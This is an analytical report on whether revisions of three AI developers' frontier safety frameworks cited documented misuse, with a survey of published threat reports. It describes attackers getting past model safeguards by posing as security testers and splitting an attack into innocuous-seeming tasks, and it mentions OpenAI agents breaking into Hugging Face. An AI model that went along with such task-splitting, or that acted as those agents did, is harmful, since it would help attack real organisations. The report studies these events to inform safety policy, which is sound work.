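# Did revisions of frontier safety frameworks cite real-world misuse? Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2023 to 2026

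## The three frameworks and their published versions

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer names the abilities that could make its most capable models severely dangerous, and describes how it will test for them and what protections it will need once a model has them. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own. METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025.

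The three oldest frontier safety frameworks are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three companies have revised their frameworks since first publishing them, Anthropic eight times. This report examines whether documented real-world misuse of their models played any part in those revisions.

The frameworks are company policies, which each company can change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that includes thresholds and to comply with it. However, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) leaves such obligations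 to separate compliance documents and describes the policy itself as voluntary.

The frameworks have also varied in how firmly they bind the companies that wrote them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.4 separates the steps Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone.

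### From threat model to safeguard

All three frameworks cover biological weapons, which makes them a convenient case to follow through.

The reasoning starts with a threat model, which describes who could do the harm, by what route, and which ability they lack without the AI. In the simplest biological case, someone with an undergraduate science degree wants to kill a great many people but doesn't know how to get hold of a dangerous pathogen, grow it and release it effectively. Most people who could teach them would refuse. A chatbot that coached them through the work would supply the missing know-how.

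Developers turn this story into a threshold, a level of capability they can look for. Anthropic's first biological threshold is reached when an AI system can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

The developer then runs evaluations to test whether a model has reached that level. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Anthropic ran uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps novices with a task. It also tested how well the model could automate steps in acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. These tests are proxies for the threshold, since a developer can't safely give a novice a pathogen to test it directly. Deciding whether a model has reached the threshold therefore takes a good deal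 of judgment.

If the developer concludes that a model has reached the threshold, or cannot rule it out, safeguards follow. A safeguard is a measure against misuse or theft of the model. For this threshold Anthropic lists:

- classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones, with exemptions for trusted users;
- red-teaming (deliberate attacks on the company's own defences) and bounties for outsiders who find a way through;
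- threat intelligence, meaning information about what attackers are doing, to keep track of jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its restrictions;
- security controls around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who copied them could run it with no classifier attached.

Anthropic's second biological threshold concerns a different attacker, a well-funded team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes that wants to design a new weapon with effects on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Such a team already has the basic skills but lacks one of the few hundred world-leading specialists the work would otherwise require, so a model reaches the threshold when it can stand in for that specialist. At this point, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to a wider range of uses and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting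 such threats early. It recommends more for the industry as a whole, probably including security close to the fourth of the five levels that the think tank RAND has defined for protecting model weights.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind word the lower threshold differently, which affects what could count as evidence. As *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes them, OpenAI asks whether a model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks whether it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to produce additional *expected* harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's wording covers only the help a model gives. Because expected harm is harm weighted by its probability, Google DeepMind's wording, read literally, also makes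 it relevant how many people would try, which no test of the model can settle.

Both companies measure against a fixed point in the past, and so does Anthropic for its second threshold, where the baseline is the best AI models of 2023. Presumably this is because, with a moving baseline, each new model would look like a small step beyond the one before, and no single step would ever count as significant.

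### What each developer calls its thresholds

Anthropic's original framework used AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In version 1.0 of the RSP, an ASL could mean either a class of models or the protections those models needed, which invited confusion. Version 2.0 used the term only for groups of safeguards and introduced "Capability Thresholds" for the abilities that trigger them. The novice threshold was labelled CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The third policy still uses ASL-3 as a name for protections that Anthropic already has in place. For more capable future models, the company no longer lists controls and instead describes the safety argument a developer should be able to make. Version 3.4 has four thresholds: the two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes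 settings, and one for the automation of research and development.

OpenAI has used two capability levels, High and Critical, since 2025. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open unprecedented pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. In biology, a model is High if it can help a novice with a known threat. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without human involvement. The earlier version of the framework also had a Medium level, which OpenAI assigned to its o1-preview model.

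The levels apply to OpenAI's Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Research Categories, which include nuclear and radiological risk, are areas that could pose severe risks but do not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decisions.

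Google DeepMind's framework uses Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Its staff identify the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then define each CCL as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of those paths. Version 3.0 has CCLs for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. The misuse CCLs include harmful manipulation, cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. By October 2026, Google was also assessing CBRN risk against a second set of levels, abbreviated TCL, in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

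Google DeepMind and OpenAI use "critical" for different levels of capability. Google DeepMind's first Critical Capability Level (CCL) for CBRN weapons concerns attackers with modest resources, which puts it much nearer to OpenAI's High threshold than to its Critical one.

### Versions and dates

Anthropic and Google DeepMind each keep a public list of versions. Anthropic's dates are those on which a version took effect.

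| Developer | Version | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 |
| Anthropic | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 |
| Anthropic | 2.1 | 31 March 2025 |
| Anthropic | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 |
| Anthropic | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 2 April 2026 |
| Anthropic | 3.2 | 29 April 2026 |
| Anthropic | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 |
| Anthropic | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Beta | December 2023 |
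| OpenAI | 2 | 15 April 2025 |
| OpenAI | Rewrite announced, no new text | 18 August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.0 | 4 February 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0 | 22 September 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 |

The three companies have published fifteen versions in all, twelve of which revise an earlier one. The revisions vary in size. Anthropic describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite, while version 3.2, nine weeks later, only gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more say over outside reviews of the company's risk reports and a right to regular briefings. The companies also publish at different rates. Google DeepMind has issued a version every seven to nine months, and Anthropic issued four between April and July 2026. OpenAI published version 2 sixteen months after its beta and announced its rewrite sixteen months after that.

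The most recent versions are less certain than the earliest ones. In mid-November 2026, the latest version on Anthropic's list was still 3.4. Google DeepMind's list ended at 3.1 in late July, which does not rule out a version from the autumn. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI planned to rewrite its framework, after its own AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI judged its Astra model to be the first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, still using the framework from April 2025. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes new practices such as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI does not appear to have published a third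 version of the framework by December 2026.

### Why the evidence behind a revision matters

An evaluation can show that a model gives a novice usable laboratory advice, but not whether any novice is asking for it. Misuse reports record detected attempts to misuse a deployed model, but they are weak evidence about what the next model will make possible. A revision may rest on either kind of evidence, on both, or on neither, as when a company rewrites a threshold because its staff found the old wording hard to apply.

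Evidence of real misuse is useful because developers can check their threat models against it. A threat model includes claims about who attacks, with what resources and by which route, and more testing of the AI model will not correct those claims if they are wrong. A developer that never made this check could spend years defending against a rare kind of attacker while somebody else did damage by a route the framework had left out.

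The objection is that frameworks exist for harms so large that the first instance already comes too late, so a sensible developer would set a threshold for an engineered pandemic before one happened. This is correct but incomplete, and OpenAI's criteria include something like it. A risk qualifies for tracking if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. None of these criteria requires that anyone has attempted the harm, and "net new" if anything favours risks without a history. OpenAI also defines its Critical level by threats that lack a precedent, which past misuse can hardly document.

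But the objection is much weaker at the High level, which covers existing pathways to harm. People carried out cyberattacks and influence campaigns long before language models, and a developer can observe whether they use its products and what they gain from them. So one would expect observed misuse to influence revisions about cyberattack or manipulation more than revisions about novel pathogens, and its absence from the cyberattack and manipulation revisions would be more surprising.

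Even then, it is unclear what to conclude when a framework doesn't mention misuse, because all three companies handle much ordinary misuse under other policies. Anthropic has a separate Usage Policy, and Google DeepMind says its framework complements wider practices that address other risks. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework, partly by investigating influence operations that use its products.

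## How to assign a reason to each change

Companies change several things in one revision and may have a different reason for each, so the first step in classifying reasons is to split each revision into its individual changes.

### From revisions to changes

The starting point is the changelog, the developer's own list of what it altered. Two alterations count as separate changes if the company could have made either without the other, so a single changelog entry can contain more than one change. In version 2.1 of its policy, for example, Anthropic listed two changes under one heading. It added a threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and it split its threshold for automated AI research into two.

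A changelog may also be incomplete. Anthropic introduced its list for version 2.0 as "the most notable changes", so finding every change requires comparing the old and new texts. For versions 2.2, 3.1 and 3.2, Anthropic published a redline, a copy with the alterations marked, which makes this quick. For other revisions, the reader may have to read the two versions side by side.

The next step is to keep changes to threat models, domains and thresholds on a main list and put changes to safeguards, governance and testing rules on a separate one. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five changes, and only the revised threshold for automated research and development stays on the main list. The other four concern which employees see unredacted risk reports, how up to date a report must be, when the company must disclose that it has redacted something, and how outside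 reviewers may divide their work. The separate list is useful because a developer might cite misuse when it tightens a safeguard even if it never does so when it moves a threshold.

Some changes are hard to classify as changes to a safeguard or to a threat model. In version 2.2, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security measures have to stop. That looks like a change to a safeguard, but a threat model also covers who might steal a model. Doubtful cases like this go on the main list, because leaving one out could remove the only change that cites misuse, while including an irrelevant one makes the total only slightly larger.

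### Where to look for the reason

The best source for a stated reason is the framework itself and its changelog, since this is the text the company formally adopts. The announcement, usually a blog post in the company's name, ranks second, and a signed post by a staff member who led the revision ranks third. A lower-ranked source can supply a reason that the higher ones leave out, but it cannot replace a reason they give.

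The order of the sources can determine which reason is assigned. For version 3.0, Anthropic's changelog gives no reasons, only a link to the announcement. In the announcement, Anthropic attributed the revision to a combination of tests that could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, a political climate hostile to regulation, and future requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the new version, published his own account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), on the same day. He described the revision as "first and foremost" a matter of learning from design flaws, and denied that a recent loss of hope in regulation had prompted it.

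Karnofsky's post suggests that Anthropic changed the policy because of its experience with the old one, whereas the announcement points to evaluation and politics. Karnofsky led the work, and his account may well be the more candid one. But he wrote that the views were his own, and this report needs the reason that the developer gave. The classification therefore follows the announcement, with a note that Karnofsky's emphasis was different.

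Outside analysts can help establish what changed, but they don't have the company's access to the reasons. They can compare two texts as well as the company can, and perhaps more fairly, since a company has an interest in calling its changes minor. For example, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, sets out how the old policy had tied levels of capability to required protections.

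This report classifies each change by the reason the company stated, even when outsiders have good grounds to suspect another motive. In comments on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader called it misleading to present the retreat from unilateral pausing as the natural development of a living document, and another complained that nobody was discussing financial conflicts of interest. Both may be right about what moved Anthropic, but the classification stays the same because Anthropic did not state the motives they suspect.

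### The seven categories

Each stated reason goes into one of seven categories.

| | Category | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed misuse | The developer points to harmful use, or attempted harmful use, of a deployed model by people, and this had already happened. |
| 2 | Own-agent incidents and other field events | The developer points to a real-world event other than misuse by people, such as a break-in by its own AI agents. |
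| 3 | Evaluation results or the limits of evaluation | The developer points to the result of a test of a model, or to something that tests cannot yet establish. |
| 4 | Experience of running the policy | The developer points to a difficulty that arose when its staff applied the policy, such as an ambiguous rule or an unworkable deadline. |
| 5 | Competition, politics or law | The developer points to the conduct of other companies, to the political climate or to a legal duty. |
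| 6 | Reasoning about threats | The developer makes a claim about attackers, routes or capabilities that a critic could dispute, and cites no evidence for it. |
| 7 | No reason given | The developer only describes the change, or names a general purpose such as clarity. |

The test for observed misuse is deliberately easy to pass. One case is enough, as is a general pattern in the accounts that a company has banned. Failed attempts count, and so does misuse of another developer's model. Attacks that a company commissions belong under evaluation, even when a red-teamer or bounty hunter gets past the defences, because these people are not trying to hurt anyone.

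Reasoning about threats can be hard to distinguish from no reason, since neither involves evidence. When Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders in version 2.2, it argued that its scenario of novices building weapons requires large numbers of people to reach a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak, one that works on all kinds of requests, is more likely than theft to give them that access. This counts as reasoning because someone could dispute it, for example by arguing that a thief might publish the weights. For the threshold on state weapons programmes in version 2.1, Anthropic's changelog only describes the capability, so that change has no stated reason.

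Every reason a developer gives for a change is recorded. If the developer says which reason mattered most, that one is marked as the main reason, but the order of a list does not count as a ranking. If it does not say, the change counts once in every category that applies, so the category totals can exceed the number of changes. The restructuring in version 3.0 counts under both "evaluation" and "competition, politics or law". The difficulty of meeting future requirements unilaterally belongs in the second category because it depends on what other companies and governments do. A reason given for a whole revision applies to each change it could explain, unless the developer ties it to a particular one.

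The rule for observed misuse is even more generous. A change counts as citing misuse if misuse is any one of its stated reasons, even a minor one. If few changes qualify, it can't be because the scoring was too strict.

### Citing misuse and mentioning it

The word "misuse" appears in every version of Anthropic's policy, but often as part of the description of a safeguard. In version 1.0, Anthropic promised that for ASL-3 models it would run classifiers to detect attempts at catastrophic misuse and keep inputs and outputs available for at least 30 days. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) required the company to check that its defences would withstand persistent attempts at misuse. Version 3.4 includes threat intelligence among its protections. These measures prepare for possible misuse, so they aren't evidence that anyone had misused a model or that Anthropic changed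 its policy as a result.

Misuse counts as a reason for a change only if the developer refers to misuse that had already happened and connects it to the change. For example, a developer would be citing misuse if it wrote that it was adding a cyberattack threshold because criminals had used its model to extort money from hospitals. It would only be mentioning misuse if it wrote that it would watch for such criminals and reconsider the threshold if it found any. It would also be a mention if the developer described the extortion in a background section but gave another reason for the threshold, although a reader could reasonably suspect a connection and should note that possibility.

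Promises to learn from future misuse are the easiest to misread, and they do not count under observed misuse. Alongside version 2.0, Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 safeguards, under which it would regularly update its classifiers with data from monitoring, incident response, its bounty programme and red-teaming. Real misuse could influence the company's defences this way. But Anthropic can retrain classifiers without changing a threshold, and in October 2024 this was still a plan. If a later revision had cited something the monitoring found, that revision would count under observed misuse.

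This method would miss any case where misuse influenced a threshold but the company never said so. Still, one would expect some passages to mention such an influence. In version 2.0, Anthropic listed the sources that informed its choice of which capabilities to prioritise: commissioned research reports, discussions with domain experts, input from forecasters, public research, conversations with other companies through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and internal discussions. The public research and the discussions could have included reports of misuse, but Anthropic named no event and connected none to its choice, so the passage fails both conditions.

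### A worked example: the evaluation interval

Under version 1.0, Anthropic had to test its models for the next level of dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the computing power used to train a model that also accounts for better training methods. It also had to check every three months whether fine-tuning and better tools had made a model more dangerous since its last test.

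In version 2.0, Anthropic kept the fourfold rule and lengthened the three months to six. It said it used calendar time for these later improvements because it had no way to measure their effect directly. The six months help determine when a model needs a full assessment but do not change any threshold, so this change belongs on the separate list, not in the main count. It is still a good example because Anthropic explained it more than once and the explanation is easy to misclassify.

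The first source to check is the changelog, where Anthropic reported that the three-month interval between evaluations had "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations" at the expense of more comprehensive testing and better methods. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes Anthropic's first review of how well it had followed the policy. The review found that staff had completed one set of evaluations three days late, using the extra days to improve the tests. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic connected these accounts, writing that it had extended the interval to avoid rushing elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance so that a test does not understate its abilities.

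This is thin evidence for doubling the interval. Anthropic published no comparison of hurried and unhurried evaluations, and a company that has just missed a deadline has an interest in finding it unreasonable. Zach Stein-Perlman compared the old rule with the new one in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) and judged the new one weaker, objecting that a promise to test "routinely" falls short of a commitment to a full assessment at least every six months. For the reason behind the change, however, he quoted Anthropic's changelog, as any outsider would have to. The reason's category does not depend on whether it was a good one.

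The reason Anthropic gave referred to something that had happened to its own staff, so the company was not only reasoning about threats. Its explanation does not concern harmful use of a model, an incident in the field, a competitor or a law. That leaves evaluation (category 3) and experience of running the policy (category 4).

The reason belongs in category 4 because Anthropic's own policy set the deadline, and the company could relieve the pressure by changing it. There is a case for evaluation, since the explanation is entirely about evaluations and the complaint that hurried testing produces poor results resembles a statement about the limits of testing. But no test result played a part in the change. The three-month schedule would have put the same pressure on the teams whatever the models scored.

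Another change in version 2.0 illustrates category 3. Under version 1.0, Anthropic had aimed for a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute, so that its tests would give warning well before a model reached the level the company was worried about. Version 2.0 dropped the figure because, according to the changelog, the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. Giving the teams another three months would not have solved that problem.

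## What misuse was publicly known when each revision was written

A developer may have revised its framework without mentioning misuse because there was none to mention. Ruling this out requires a record of what was public on the day of each revision. Most of the evidence comes from the developers' own threat reports, which describe people their security teams caught abusing AI models. OpenAI published its first threat report in February 2024, eight months before the earliest of the twelve revisions.

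### Cyberattacks

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) announced that the company had closed the accounts of five state-affiliated hacking groups, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups mostly used the models for ordinary office work, such as translating technical papers, looking up public information and finding errors in code. Some also drafted text probably meant for phishing (tricking people into giving away access to their systems). The Russian group, which Microsoft links to military intelligence, asked about satellite communications and radar imaging.

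OpenAI judged that its models gave such groups "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what they could get from public tools that don't use AI. Microsoft's companion report, *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), describes the same five groups in more detail and mentions no significant attack that used the models. Neither company said how many accounts or victims there were.

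OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 operations in 2024 by 9 October, when it published *Influence and cyber operations*. The most worrying users were members of CyberAv3ngers, a group that public reports have tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guards and to attacks on industrial control systems, including one at a Pennsylvania water authority in 2023. They asked ChatGPT for the default passwords of industrial equipment and for help with scripts, some of which searched for vulnerable systems. However, attackers would previously have found much of this information with a search engine.

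OpenAI saw no evidence that misuse had led to "meaningful breakthroughs" in creating malware, which it said was consistent with its assessment of GPT-4o under the Preparedness Framework. Because the misuse reports and test results were consistent in 2024, a developer that cited only its tests left out very little.

Google's findings in January 2025 were similar. According to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, state-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had misused the Gemini chatbot without finding any novel techniques. Iranian groups used it most. The Hacker News (2025) quoted Google's security team as saying that attackers were "finding productivity gains but not yet developing novel capabilities".

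The claims became stronger in August 2025, when Anthropic (2025) reported a case of data extortion, the theft of data followed by a demand for payment. The attacker had used Claude Code, which lets the model write and run software, but humans still directed the operation closely. In another case, Anthropic concluded that someone had used Claude to produce working malware whose core components they could not have built or fixed alone.

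Earlier reports had mostly described attackers who saved time, but here Anthropic claimed that Claude had supplied a skill the attacker lacked, which is the kind of help that threat models are about. However, Anthropic was inferring the attacker's abilities from their requests to Claude, and it could hardly know what they would have managed with another company's model.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 5 November 2025, describes five malware families with new AI features, three of which Google had observed in real operations. In one operation, Russian state hackers attacked Ukraine with a program that used a language model to generate commands, then ran them to collect documents. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model during a live operation. The hackers used a version of Qwen through Hugging Face, and Google did not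 say how many victims there were. Another program, designed to evade antivirus software by having Gemini rewrite its code, was still experimental and could not yet break into anything.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, describes the most serious misuse that any of the three developers had disclosed before the last revision. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

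The operators gave Claude Code a target and falsely claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. Their software then split each attack into small technical tasks, which looked harmless individually, and gave them to several copies of Claude. These copies mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen credentials and sorted the data they found. The operators approved the major steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operators spent two to ten minutes on it.

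Anthropic estimates, from the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. This figure doesn't measure how much more dangerous the group became. GTG-1002 was already well resourced and relied overwhelmingly on openly available security tools. Claude mainly let it work faster and attack many targets at once with few people.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operators down. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so someone had to check its results. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. It thought attackers were probably using other companies' models in the same way, but it was extrapolating from one case.

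### Cyberattacks in 2026

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) still described AI's benefits to attackers mainly as productivity gains. The 11 May edition reported a new kind of case, in which criminals were planning a mass attack with an exploit for a zero-day (a software flaw unknown to its maker). Google had high confidence that they had used an AI model to find and exploit the flaw.

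The evidence for this was largely the style of the code, which contained textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score, both typical of a language model. Google did not think the criminals had used Gemini but could not say which model they had used. The exploit got around the second step of a login but required a valid username and password first. Google worked with the software's maker to stop the campaign, possibly before anyone used the exploit, and there were no known victims.

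Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes larger cases. A Russian-speaking group, whose methods were consistent with state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware and to modify the malware until they no longer did. In another case, criminals used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and stealing data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Members of the same criminal network also claimed they could control home electric-car chargers, but Anthropic did not confirm this.

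The September report covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, when the developers published six of the twelve revisions. But it came out after all twelve, so outsiders could not have expected any of them to cite it.

### Influence operations and fraud

There are almost as many reports on propaganda as on hacking, but they describe smaller effects. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) covers five campaigns: two from Russia, one from China, one from Iran and one by an Israeli company. The operators used OpenAI's models to write comments and articles in several languages, invent names and biographies for fake accounts, and in some cases reply to their own posts.

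OpenAI rated the campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which measures the impact of influence operations from 1 to 6. None scored higher than 2, the level for a campaign that posts on several platforms without spreading into real communities. OpenAI acknowledged that it does not always know how people distribute the text its models produce, so it may have missed some of the audience.

Its October 2024 report gave the same low rating to four networks that had posted about elections. The report's case with the most reach on social media was a hoax about the use of AI.

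OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) adds two groups that appeared to come from China. One had used, or tried to use, AI models in connection with an apparent surveillance operation, and the other had produced anti-American articles in Spanish. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, across scams, hacking, propaganda and state repression.

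Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude*, published on 23 April 2025, described an influence service for hire. According to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Exploited to Operate 100+ Fake Political Personas* (2025), the unidentified operators ran 100 personas on Facebook and X that engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. The personas promoted moderate political views for or against European, Iranian, Emirati and Kenyan interests. The operation had a wider reach than OpenAI had found for the campaigns in its May 2024 report, but the figures cover only engagement, not whether the personas changed anyone's mind.

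In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that propagandists were using Gemini for research, articles and code. It had not found the resulting content in circulation and saw no new capability in their campaigns.

Anthropic's September 2026 report gives the clearest figures on fraud. A Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps and advertised the service as fully human, though Claude played most of the potential partners. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 of these AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. The studio hired real people for video calls, which Claude could not make. None of the three frameworks treats fraud as a domain, so even overwhelming evidence of it would not necessarily have given a developer a reason to change a threshold.

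### Biological and chemical weapons

No comparable public evidence existed for biological weapons until September 2026, when Anthropic published five cases. Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no private company had previously shared evidence of potential misuse of its platform to develop such weapons.

This silence was partly due to what the threat reports were designed to cover. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) has chapters on government-backed hackers and on propagandists, arranged by country, but none that would naturally cover misuse by a biologist. OpenAI's October 2024 report has a similar scope. Microsoft's 2024 report mentions nuclear weapons only because North Korean hackers were looking for organisations and experts that study their country's programme.

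All five of Anthropic's cases concern dual-use research, which can lead to medicines as well as weapons:

- A platform that evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions served dozens of life scientists. One request, which Claude's classifier blocked, was for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The work was to take place at a military research institute.
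- A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how avian influenza adapts to mammals. Classifiers kept this work to Anthropic's weakest class of models, and the company judged that Claude had given mostly clerical help.
- A customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The planned experiments would have weakened a virus, and the classifiers did not block the request.
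- A researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of animal venoms and a system for optimising them. The stated goal was to develop medicines, but some of the molecules acted on targets associated with paralysis.
- Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions vague in progress reports.

The venom and toxin cases are the closest of the five to chemical weapons. Claude's classifiers are designed to allow most of that work because they are meant to stop novices from obtaining known weapons with catastrophic potential.

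It's debatable whether any of the five cases counts as observed misuse. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm, and it banned the users in the two toxin cases for evading its regional restrictions. It also says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat that Claude has made worse. But they do show that researchers at state-linked institutions want these models enough to use them covertly.

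The people in these five cases are trained scientists with access to laboratories. They are much closer to the well-funded team in Anthropic's second biological threshold, and none resembles the novice in its first. This might be a reason to worry more about the second threshold, but five cases that Anthropic chose to publish cannot show how common either kind of attacker is.

### Why detected misuse is a partial sample

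Developers often learn about an attacker from someone else. Microsoft identified the infrastructure of the hackers in the February 2024 report and shared its findings with OpenAI. Separate tips led OpenAI to CyberAv3ngers and to SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese group that was sending malicious emails to OpenAI's employees. Groups that security researchers already follow are therefore likely to be over-represented in the public record, and a newcomer working alone is easier to miss.

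Even when a developer finds the right account, it sees only part of the operation. OpenAI found that attackers mostly used its models after setting up email and social media accounts but before releasing malware or propaganda. Attackers can also split the work across several companies' models. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for images and suggested replies, so no company could see the whole operation from its own logs.

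Some misuse leaves little or nothing in a developer's logs. Anyone can download an open model such as Qwen and run it on their own computer, where no company monitors the conversations. Users of hosted models can also hide their activity. The platform in the chikungunya case routed its traffic through the United States and used a service that did not retain the content of conversations. Its developers later used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the associated accounts, the operator returned within days.

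Developers then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as the most notable and novel it has found, rather than as typical misuse. This selection leaves out most ordinary misuse and may make attackers look more sophisticated than they usually are. A developer may also want the cases to show that its detection works or to support a policy it already favours, as when Anthropic used the biology cases to argue for giving advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users.

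We cannot use the threat reports to measure how much misuse there is, and the absence of a case from them is weak evidence that nothing happened. But one published case is enough for the question of citations, because once a company's own security team had described an attack in detail, the people revising the framework could cite it.

### What was public on the day of each revision

A company can know about misuse months before the public does. Google identified the Russian malware in June 2025 and reported it in November, after Google DeepMind had published version 3.0 of its framework. Google DeepMind may have known about the malware when it wrote that version, because Google's security team shares such findings with it, and it has used them to strengthen its models.

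Anthropic discovered or banned the users in four of its five biology cases in May 2026. It published version 3.3 of its policy on 26 May and version 3.4 in July, but did not make the cases public until September. If the cases influenced either version, outsiders could not have known at the time.

The table lists the most serious misuse that each revision could have cited. Confirmed harm or contact with real people ranks above attempts, and attempts are ranked by how much damage the attacker intended. The influence-for-hire service therefore ranks above CyberAv3ngers in May 2025, though a reader who gives more weight to intentions might reverse them. The last column gives the number of days between the threat report and the revision, because a company can hardly be expected to account for a report published the week before. The final row is OpenAI's announcement of a rewrite, which is not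 itself a revision.

When the first four revisions were written, the model had added little in even the strongest publicly known case of misuse. Every revision from February 2026 onwards came more than three months after the GTG-1002 report. The lack of a misuse citation is therefore much more informative for a cyberattack threshold in 2026 than in 2024, but it means little for a biological threshold at any of these dates.

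| Revision | Date | Most serious misuse already public | Reported by | Days public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | CyberAv3ngers' research on industrial equipment | OpenAI | 6 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | CyberAv3ngers' research on industrial equipment | OpenAI | 118 |
| Anthropic 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | CyberAv3ngers' research on industrial equipment | OpenAI | 173 |
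| OpenAI 2 | 15 April 2025 | CyberAv3ngers' research on industrial equipment | OpenAI | 188 |
| Anthropic 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Influence-for-hire service with 100 personas | Anthropic | 21 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Data extortion with Claude Code | Anthropic | 26 |
| Anthropic 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | GTG-1002 espionage campaign | Anthropic | 103 |
| Anthropic 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | GTG-1002 espionage campaign | Anthropic | 140 |
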